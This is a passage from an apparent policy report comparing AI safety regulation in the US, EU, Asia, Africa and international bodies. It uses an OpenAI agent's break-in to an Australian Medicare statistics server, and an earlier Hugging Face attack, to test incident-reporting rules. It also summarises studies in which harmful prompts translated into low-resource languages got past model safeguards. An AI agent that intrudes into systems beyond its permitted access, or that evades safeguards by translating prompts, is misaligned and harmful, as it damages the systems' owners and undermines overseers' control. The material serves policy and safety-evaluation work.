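- **Which models.** The EU's basic duties start at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold. Michigan's bill counts money instead. It covers a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in a year, apparently in order to catch cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1.
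- **Which risks.** All the US texts cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
- **How much harm.** The current US texts set the bar for catastrophe at 50 or 100 victims or $1 billion in damage. The EU counts a single death, as well as disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

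The EU Act also applies well beyond model developers. Haley Fine, a company lawyer, notes that SB 53 is very unlikely to apply to a business that builds an app on someone else's frontier model, because the business is not training a model (Fine, *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*). The EU Act can cover that business as a provider or deployer.

CSIS attributes the agreement on measures partly to the people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote California's expert report and was vice-chair of another group on the Code. The same few companies commented on all the drafts, while people from poorer countries were largely absent.

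Because the drafters did not reach the four measures independently, their agreement is weaker evidence that the measures are the right ones. The agreement is also narrower than the word "international" suggests. Apart from the Seoul pledges, the only non-American text in the comparison is European, and neither China nor South Korea is included. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone could accept.

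### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China. They looked for rules on four successive steps: assessing severe risks; testing models; banning some uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions act on at least three of the four steps, or fifteen excluding rules made below national level.

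Far fewer jurisdictions have made these rules binding. Of 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own that covers general-purpose AI.

The paper also shows where the chain from disclosure to consequence breaks:

- Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 rely on self-assessment. Thirty allow or require an independent evaluator, and some of these leave the choice to the company.
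- Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.
- Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detecting a breach.
- Of 27 provisions on incident reporting, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

The figure for risk assessments looks worse than it is, because public authorities carry out almost half of the assessments themselves and don't need to send each other the results. The self-assessment figure is more troubling, since most provisions name a kind of test without stating what counts as a pass. Only two provisions in the sample call for "uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. Four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those are in a single framework from New South Wales, Australia.

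Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would rely less on companies' own claims. According to Schwab and colleagues, both would let a regulator accredit outside AI auditors, although the Kenyan parliament's digest of its bill does not mention this.

The mapping is a working paper, and its data end on 30 July 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers began and before Australia proposed its regulator. It leaves out all defence rules, as well as the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Its twenty jurisdictions were selected rather than randomly sampled, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole.

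An AI model helped code 471 of the 587 records, including 98 from translated texts. Researchers checked each of these against the original source and asked outside experts to review the findings for each jurisdiction. These checks reduce the risk of error but do not remove it.

The researchers took many of their definitions from the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains why the EU covers the four steps most completely. Legal form also doesn't fully predict what companies do. In Japan, for example, an expert told the researchers that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

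### Four other combinations

Singapore publishes methods that companies can use voluntarily. Its government offers a testing toolkit called AI Verify, which lists specific technical attacks to try, and a 2026 starter kit for testing apps built on language models. It issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A separate framework on generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not define that level.

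Canada has focused on public testing capacity. Its 2026 strategy includes a promise to expand its safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but puts no testing duty on developers. Canada also has a voluntary code, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

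The United Arab Emirates works through its financial regulator, the Central Bank, whose 2026 guidance note tells licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A firm that ignores the note risks losing its licence. The Emirates also set up a federal AI and data authority with enforcement powers in June 2026, but Schwab and colleagues found no duty there to report serious AI incidents.

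Vietnam, which neither comparison covers, chose a general AI statute. Its National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's Act, it puts heavier duties on riskier systems.

### One break-in under each set of rules

The Medicare breach shows what these differences mean in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent entered the statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

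Suppose the same thing happened to a government health-statistics site in each jurisdiction, and the developer was subject to that jurisdiction's law and found out on 12 August. The table does not cover general privacy or criminal law.

| Rules | Would a report be due? | From whom, to whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Developer to AI Office | 17 August (5 days) |
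| California | Probably not | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | If due, 27 August (15 days) |
| New York and Illinois (not yet in operation) | Probably not | Developer to the state | If due, 15 August in New York (72 hours), 27 August in Illinois (15 days) |
| China | If the breach was serious enough | Operator of the site to the authorities | In most cases, 4 hours |
| India | Probably, as a cyber incident | Operator of the site, and perhaps the developer, to the national computer emergency team, CERT-In | 6 hours |
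| South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom | No | – | – |
| Australia today | No | – | – |
| Australia's planned standards | Very probably | Developer to new regulator | "Rapidly", not yet defined |
| Brazil's bill | If it was a serious security incident | Developer to the authority | Left to later rules |
| Kenya, Nigeria | No | – | – |

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no channel for incident reports. Schwab and colleagues found one in guidelines for Korean financial firms, but these are voluntary and would not cover a health website. In the summer, the ministry was consulting on a further notice for the largest models.

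In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could decide whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The rapid review asked ministers to consider a reporting duty that would cover the Medicare breach even if no one was hurt.

### How the definition of harm decides the answer

California and the EU reach different answers mainly because their rules cover different harms. Most of SB 53's categories require injury or mass damage, and the agent caused neither. The remaining category requires an attempt to deceive OpenAI, and the tabled documents describe none.

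The EU's Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, so the argument there would be about the word "serious". OpenAI could say that the agent saw only general data and some program files. The AI Office could reply that an outsider had run commands on a government server. OpenAI could also rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing, whose scope is still in dispute.

The gap would be wider if the agent had copied 10,000 patients' records. The EU would have a much stronger case that this was a serious breach, and could also treat it as serious harm to people's fundamental rights. California would still probably receive no report, because a privacy violation is not a bodily injury and the damage would be unlikely to reach $1 billion. If the agent had put a hospital payment system out of action for a week, the developer might have to tell the AI Office within two days, but a report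 in California would again depend on whether anyone had been hurt. Both would clearly require a report only if a patient had died because the developer lost control of the model. The deadline would then be ten days in the EU and normally fifteen in California.

The deadlines CSIS lists give developers longer to report under EU rules than under US bills only when the comparison is with New York or there is an imminent danger to life. Otherwise, the usual US limit is the same as the EU's longest, so the list doesn't support CSIS's broader claim that the EU allows more time than most US bills.

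Who has to report an incident can matter more than the deadline. China and India have the shortest deadlines in the table, but both rely at least partly on the victim to report, and Services Australia did not know it was a victim. Its staff first saw OpenAI's email on 11 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, and confirmed the weakness four days later. Even a 15-day deadline for the developer, counted from 12 August, would have informed the agency two weeks earlier than OpenAI's email did.

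None of these rules deals well with many small incidents. Gomez and colleagues, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Act has a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. If the review had found a hundred similar break-ins at a hundred agencies, SB 53 would still assess the damage from each one separately, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to come from "a single incident".

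## Why priorities differ between regions

Governments facing the same AI models have written very different rules. Five features of a country might explain why, and each leads to a prediction:

- **Frontier developers:** governments that host them will regulate models, and the rest will regulate uses.
- **State capacity:** governments with more money and staff will write stricter rules.
- **Inherited law:** governments will extend the laws and agencies they already have.
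- **Industrial ambition:** governments that want a large AI industry will keep rules light.
- **Exposure to harm:** governments will act first on the harms that their own people suffer most.

### Where the developers are

A government has most influence over companies it can license and tax. Schwab and colleagues point out that governments outside the United States and China lack this influence over frontier developers. This helps explain why India puts its binding duties on platforms and why Kenya's bill bears most heavily on local deployers, while California wrote a law on models.

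Rules on large models do not always follow where developers are based. The EU hosts no developer above California's threshold but has the most detailed duties on models. South Korea also has duties for very large models, and Australia plans some. The United States hosts most of the leading developers but has no federal statute on them.

One reason priorities differ is that AI developers have influence over the governments that host them. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. A country without frontier developers risks less by writing strict rules for them, because foreign companies bear most of the cost.

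### Money and staff

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the computing resources, economies and workforces of eight jurisdictions. They conclude that a government's capacity shows which commitments it can carry out, but does not determine how good its rules are. Capacity does not predict how strict the rules are either. Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years but relies on voluntary toolkits. Japan opened a public supercomputer with 6,128 advanced AI chips in January 2025 and passed an AI law without penalties the same year.

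Kenya is drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample, although it scored lowest when Schwab and colleagues rated their jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy and governance. Kenya scored 3.42, while France had the highest score at 8.15.

Part of this puzzle comes from comparing Kenya's bill with enacted laws. A single senator introduced the bill, and a Senate committee advised against it. A legislator spends almost nothing to propose strict duties, but the state has to pay to enforce them. Enforcement capacity may therefore have more influence on whether a bill becomes law than on what it contains.

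### The laws that were already there

Inherited law is the best of the five explanations for the form that rules take. About four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The EU adapted product-safety law, China extended its control of online content, and India amended its rules for internet platforms. Brazil's bill gives the main role to the data protection authority.

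Administrative habits and domestic politics help explain why Japan and South Korea passed different laws. Both countries are rich, want a strong AI industry and host no developer known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so those factors alone would lead us to expect similar laws. Japanese companies usually follow ministries' advice, which makes a law without penalties more useful there than elsewhere. South Korea's legislators merged 19 bills into a statute with inspections and fines, which suggests strong demand in parliament for binding rules.

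But the contrast is smaller in practice, because South Korea's ministry has also relied on consultation and advice and has not yet begun to impose its fines, which are small. A company that ignored the rules in either country in 2026 had more reason to worry about bad publicity or damaging its relations with the ministry than about a fine.

Inherited law is a weaker guide to a government's concerns, and some governments borrow from abroad rather than build on it. Kenya's four risk levels, for example, resemble the EU's, and its bill would create a new commissioner even though the country already has a data protection office.

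### Industrial ambition

Schwab and colleagues note that much national AI policy aims to secure a share of the benefits through computing power, skills, AI in local languages and support for industry. They say this is the more pressing concern for many governments. India and Japan fit the prediction that ambition in AI leads to light rules. South Korea is just as ambitious and still passed a binding law, though most of the law's articles promote AI.

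In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety, security and civil rights. A replacement order called for a plan centred on US leadership and the removal of barriers to AI development. The dangers of AI had not fallen that month, so they cannot explain the sudden change in policy. The United States also had a large economic stake in AI. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite.

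New officials may also judge the same dangers differently, so this does not prove that the administration acted to benefit companies. The administration took more interest in safety in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos showed what such models could do to software security, although its ambition to lead in AI had not weakened.

### Safeguards in languages other than English

People in different countries may face different risks from the same model. Developers mostly use English when they train models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

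More recent tests mostly find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 75 harmful prompts per language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 are different models, so comparing their results does not directly measure progress.

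*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language judged a sample of about 120 answers per model in each language and recorded whether the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Yoruba | Harmful answers, Pidgin | Yoruba prompts understood |
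|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |

GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones. Qwen3 looks very safe in Yoruba, but it understood almost none of the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B has the same problem, so some of its harmless answers in the five-language test may also have been nonsense. The comprehension figures are rough. The annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe unless they counted some refusals as failures to understand.

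Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba, and its responses were no more harmful in Yoruba than in English, so a developer can avoid a safety gap between the two languages. Nigerians' exposure to harmful responses therefore depends on which model they use. None of the six models tested is a current flagship, and the newest models may do better.

Other evidence points the same way:

- In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), researchers examined models' internal activity. In most pairings of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that English prompts did. This does not measure how often the models gave harmful answers.
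- A 2025 exercise that Singapore ran in ten Asia-Pacific languages found more successful attacks in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).
- Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, put 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages to ten models. An AI judge rated 18.7% of the 60,000 answers unsafe. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same rating in every language. That is a demanding standard, because a refusal in Tamil and a safe answer in Hindi count as a disagreement. The models also refused some harmless requests.

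Public institutes from nine jurisdictions, including Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the UK, jointly tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were slightly less safe in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

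In the joint test, safeguards were weak in the languages of both Japan and South Korea, but only South Korea chose a law with penalties. This weakens the case that exposure explains the two countries' laws.

Capacity also limits what a government can learn about its people's exposure. Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote up the results, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

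If this kind of exposure drove policy, governments would require safety tests in local languages before companies release a model. India secured only a voluntary commitment to such tests at its 2026 summit. Anyanwu and colleagues urge Nigerian policymakers to require these tests before deployment.

### Fraud, elections and work

Exposure to deepfakes better explains India's rules on them, since officials acted on a harm that people there were already reporting. Political content is also a concern in Nigeria. Anyanwu and colleagues found that the six models they tested refused 40% of requests for political manipulation in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. A campaign that wanted false stories in Yoruba would have had few requests refused, although the stories might have been badly written.

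Such tests show what a model will do, but they provide little information about how many people lose money to voice-cloning scams or lose work to software. Schwab and colleagues cite a database that recorded 362 AI incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They say such counts suggest a rising trend but are incomplete. A global total also cannot show whether AI harms Kenyans more than Canadians, and a country where few journalists report on AI may appear safer than it is.

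### What people fear

If governments followed public opinion, the most worried countries would have the strictest rules. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how many people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and, for this question, 5,023 Americans in June.

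| Country | More concerned than excited | AI rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | State laws; no federal statute |
| Australia | 49% | Mandatory standards planned for 2027 |
| Brazil | 48% | Bill |
| United Kingdom | 39% | No AI statute; testing by agreement |
| Kenya | 31% | Bill |
| Japan | 28% | Law without penalties |
| Nigeria | 24% | Draft bill |
| India | 19% | Compulsory labels; voluntary guidelines |
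| South Korea | 16% | Binding law |

South Koreans were the least worried of the 25 publics surveyed, yet South Korea has the only general AI law with fines in this table. Americans were among the most worried, and the share who are worried has risen since. It was 52% in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, up from 37% in 2021. But since January 2025, the US federal government has mostly tried to remove or block AI rules.

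Some people may be unconcerned about AI because they know little about it, not because they feel safe. About half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. In India, 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States, so Indians may see less need to press for a new law.

The question also wasn't about what people feared, so the answers can't show whether Brazilians worry about scams and Australians about jobs. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but that poll doesn't show this either. Asked to look five years ahead, slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as a leading worry, which put it above immigration and energy security.

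Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 70% of people surveyed thought AI regulation was necessary and 43% considered existing laws sufficient. Half of respondents in emerging economies believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks.

### What changed Australia's mind

Australia's government dropped plans for mandatory guardrails in December 2025, but by November 2026 it was proposing a regulator with penalties. In those eleven months the country gained no frontier developer and still wanted companies to train models there, so neither factor explains the reversal. Public concern alone does not explain it either, because Australians were already worried before the government dropped the guardrails.

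The biggest change was in the evidence of danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the month in which Albanese promised national standards. The Medicare breach became public in September, though the agent had entered the portal in June without anyone in the government knowing. Governments respond to the harms they learn about, so countries with no incident reporting have a reason to keep believing they are safe.

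### Risk or interest

A government may choose light rules because its people face little danger or because its companies would gain, and the law can look the same in both cases. Officials in India made a claim about risk when they said the country had no reason to slow down because it was not at the frontier. But India also subsidises companies that are training models, so it has an interest in not slowing down.

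Economic interest can also lead to strict rules. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models on schedule, and most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American. It postponed the high-risk duties, which would have reached many European employers, banks and software firms. This is consistent with the EU protecting its own businesses. But the standards for high-risk systems were in fact late, and the general-purpose duties also apply to France's Mistral.

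Timing is the most useful evidence for telling the two motives apart. If a government tightens its rules after an incident, even though its companies stand to lose, it is probably responding to risk. In California, for example, Newsom sought stronger measures after the summer's attacks, although the developers are major employers in his state. If rules loosen after an election or lobbying, without new evidence about safety, the cause is more likely to be interest or ideology. Drafts and consultation responses can also help, because they show which clauses were dropped and who had objected to them.

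A government's claim to be protecting people is also more credible if it treats foreign and domestic companies alike when they cause the same harm. India's labelling rules fall heavily on foreign platforms such as Instagram. The government's claim would be stronger if an Indian app that spread deepfakes faced the same deadlines and lost its immunity just as readily.

A government that believes the risk is low should be willing to measure it. India's committee wanted evidence of harm in India before recommending new law, and proposed an incident database that could supply it. If the government builds the database, publishes the results and tests the main models in Indian languages, others can check whether the risk is low enough to justify light rules. Without that evidence, the government cannot cite a lack of recorded harm as a reason not to regulate further.

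A country's self-interest can be a good reason to prefer lighter rules. Cheap medical advice or crop forecasts could help many people in a country with few doctors or agronomists, and strict rules might delay them. Lighter rules are harder to justify when companies gain and other people bear the risk, as when a lender saves money by using a model that wrongly rejects borrowers.

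## Whether one framework can serve every region

Governments rank the risks of AI differently, but many now want some common rules. The attempts range from a voluntary questionnaire to a treaty, and none has yet put an enforceable duty on an AI developer.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | Public answers to common questions | Running since February 2025 |
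| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories | Treaty duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not in force in late October 2026 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN member states; 40 experts on the panel | Research assessments and discussion | Created in August 2025 |
| September 2026 statement | 20 states | Request to explore a new institution | Statement only |
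| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies at first | Pledges on testing, incidents and shutdown | Signed on 9 November 2026; still open |
| Technology stability board | Proposed by Canada | Monitoring and recommendations | Not confirmed by 3 December 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Proposed in July 2025 |

### The questionnaire, the treaty and the UN

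In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large industrial democracies started the Hiroshima Process and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly high-income countries, began collecting reports on how companies follow the code. Companies answer questions on subjects such as how they identify risks and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations submitted reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

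Companies that file answer the same questions, so their answers are easier to compare than safety frameworks that each company structures in its own way. But companies describe their own practices, the OECD does not test the descriptions, and a company that files nothing faces no penalty.

The G7 has struggled to go further. Its digital ministers promised a "comprehensive and responsible approach" to digital technologies in May 2026. Its leaders met in June but did not agree on a joint AI declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*. French President Emmanuel Macron said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards.

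In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe can join. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

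On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China, South Korea, Australia, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which needed four more ratifications to enter into force. At least three of those had to come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one.

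Even once the treaty is in force, it might change little for companies. Each party chooses how to deal with the private sector. Norway has declared that it will apply the main chapters to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will implement the treaty through its AI Act, so a company that already complies with the Act would probably notice no difference.

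*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now mainly signals support. Governments improve their reputation by signing and can put off changing their own laws. Signing does have some legal effect, because general treaty law forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and monitor how states apply it, but could not punish anyone.

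The UN has by far the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess research on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel can tell a small country what researchers know about a risk without that country paying for its own studies. Neither body can demand documents from a company, and their mandates exclude military AI.

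China presents its proposals as a way to give developing countries a larger say and more access to the technology. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Many governments may care more about access than about another code of conduct. But China is a weaker model for accountability, because it does not publish the security assessments its developers file.

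### Proposals after the summer's attacks

On 22 September 2026, 20 states issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) names Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey among them. The signatories noted that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. Such a body would be much stronger than the UN panel, but the signatories committed only to the idea of exploring it. The same day, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

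Canada's technology stability board would be weaker and perhaps easier to create. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something had to be set up "very quickly" but did not confirm that the board would be created, according to Global News (2026).

The comparison with finance is imperfect because few countries have an agency with powers over AI developers like those of bank supervisors. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind anyone either, but central banks and finance ministries sit on it, and national supervisors can inspect a bank and restrict its business. Recommendations from a technology board would often reach officials who could not act on them.

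Companies as well as states signed the Paris Call, which Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

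Official copies of the declaration differ slightly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of states and leaves Sakana AI out of the list of companies. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra states but not the missing company. The text varies too. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

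The signatories made several fairly concrete commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models.
- Developers will be able to shut down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use.
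- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

The third commitment covers situations like the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

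*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, said the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each company can still decide which test result would stop a release. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) adds that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The Canadian technology site BetaKit questions how much the pledges can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

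Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Chatham House, had argued that governments would coordinate properly only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions. Schwab and colleagues summarise the obstacles they identified: private firms hold the data on what models can do, the great powers are rivals, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. The summer's attacks led to the burst of diplomacy that one would expect from this argument, but they removed none of those obstacles.

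### The case for one framework

Developers sell largely the same models in São Paulo, Stockholm and Nairobi. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, it can do so in all three cities, so a second identical test adds little. Sharing test results would help most in countries that cannot afford their own testing institute.

AI incidents, like the models themselves, cross borders easily. In the Medicare case, officials in Canberra depended on people in California to notice the breach and tell them. According to Uuk, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN, and hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterms will make one easier to reach.

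Common reports would also let authorities see patterns. Ten regulators might each record a small break-in as minor, but a common form with a question about related incidents would show them that the break-ins were part of one problem.

The argument from cost has less evidence behind it. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, writes that an organisation operating across Canada faces five sets of rules with different triggers for an assessment. He claims that separate assessments take 12 to 16 weeks and produce three to five unconnected sets of documents. But he gives no source for these figures, and his company developed the framework he recommends. Four different forms would certainly burden a ten-person firm that sells hiring software in four countries, but they would hardly affect a company as large as OpenAI.

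### The case against

Identical rules suit states with similar capacity to enforce them. A duty to send evaluations to a national authority achieves little if nobody there can interpret them, and Kenya's proposed AI commissioner has no guaranteed budget. If negotiators write the rules for countries like Kenya, they may require too little of the EU, but if they write them for the EU, poorer countries may adopt duties they never enforce.

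The harms people suffer also differ by region. They include deepfakes in India and AI safeguards that fail in Yoruba, and a framework that concentrates on biological weapons and loss of control may not cover them.

Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji (2026) object to who writes the rules, documenting how international AI governance has marginalised the priorities of the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live. The Council of Europe convention illustrates their point. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate it, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

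Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to change this. A strategy like the African Union's lets governments settle what they want before they consider a text others have drafted, but it does not give them access to a foreign developer's files.

Of these objections, only the difference in harms is an argument against identical rules as such, and it applies mainly to how people use AI in a particular place. Weak capacity is a reason to share test results, since countries without testers need them most. Governments could answer the complaint about exclusion by bringing more countries into the negotiations and paying for their experts to attend.

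### Whether EU rules spread by themselves

If companies followed EU law everywhere, other governments would have less need for a treaty. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, and it happened to some extent with data protection. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies rebuilt their systems for storing personal data and recording consent, and then had little reason to run weaker ones for other customers.

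Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that EU rules will spread worldwide again with AI, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. It can give European customers full risk assessments and other customers the minimum their own law requires. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risk may eventually mean changing the model itself. Even then, EU rules would shape the model only if the EU specified them early enough.

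Iradukunda (2025) expects the EU's Code of Practice to become the minimum standard worldwide for companies that have signed it. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it, and it would be costly for these companies to build a different model for each market.

The two positions conflict less when the Code's duties are considered separately. When a developer tests a model for biological risks and protects its weights from theft, the same work benefits people in Lagos and Lyon. Under the Code, companies send model reports to the AI Office, and incident notices to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but they don't have to send anything to regulators outside the EU. Christoph is right about these reporting duties, and a regulator in Lagos would need the reports and notices to check anything.

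Safety measures are also less tied to the model than Iradukunda's argument requires. Many are filters that a company runs alongside the model and can switch on or off, as OpenAI did for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company could use stricter filters in one region than in another. Some companies also build for a single market if it is large enough; Apple, for example, trained a separate model for China.

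EU rules can also spread when legislators elsewhere copy them. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's briefing, matches four California laws with articles of the EU's AI Act and suggests that clients run one compliance programme for both. The laws cover companion chatbots, training data, the marking of AI-generated content and frontier models. California moved the start of its marking law to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's labelling duties began. The shared date suggests some deliberate coordination, but similar concerns can also produce similar laws. SB 53, the frontier model law, also differs from the EU rules in its compute threshold and its definition of harm.

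A country that copies another's AI law does not gain access to the evidence collected under the original. If Kenya adopts the EU's four risk levels, its commissioner still cannot read the files that a developer has submitted to EU regulators.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

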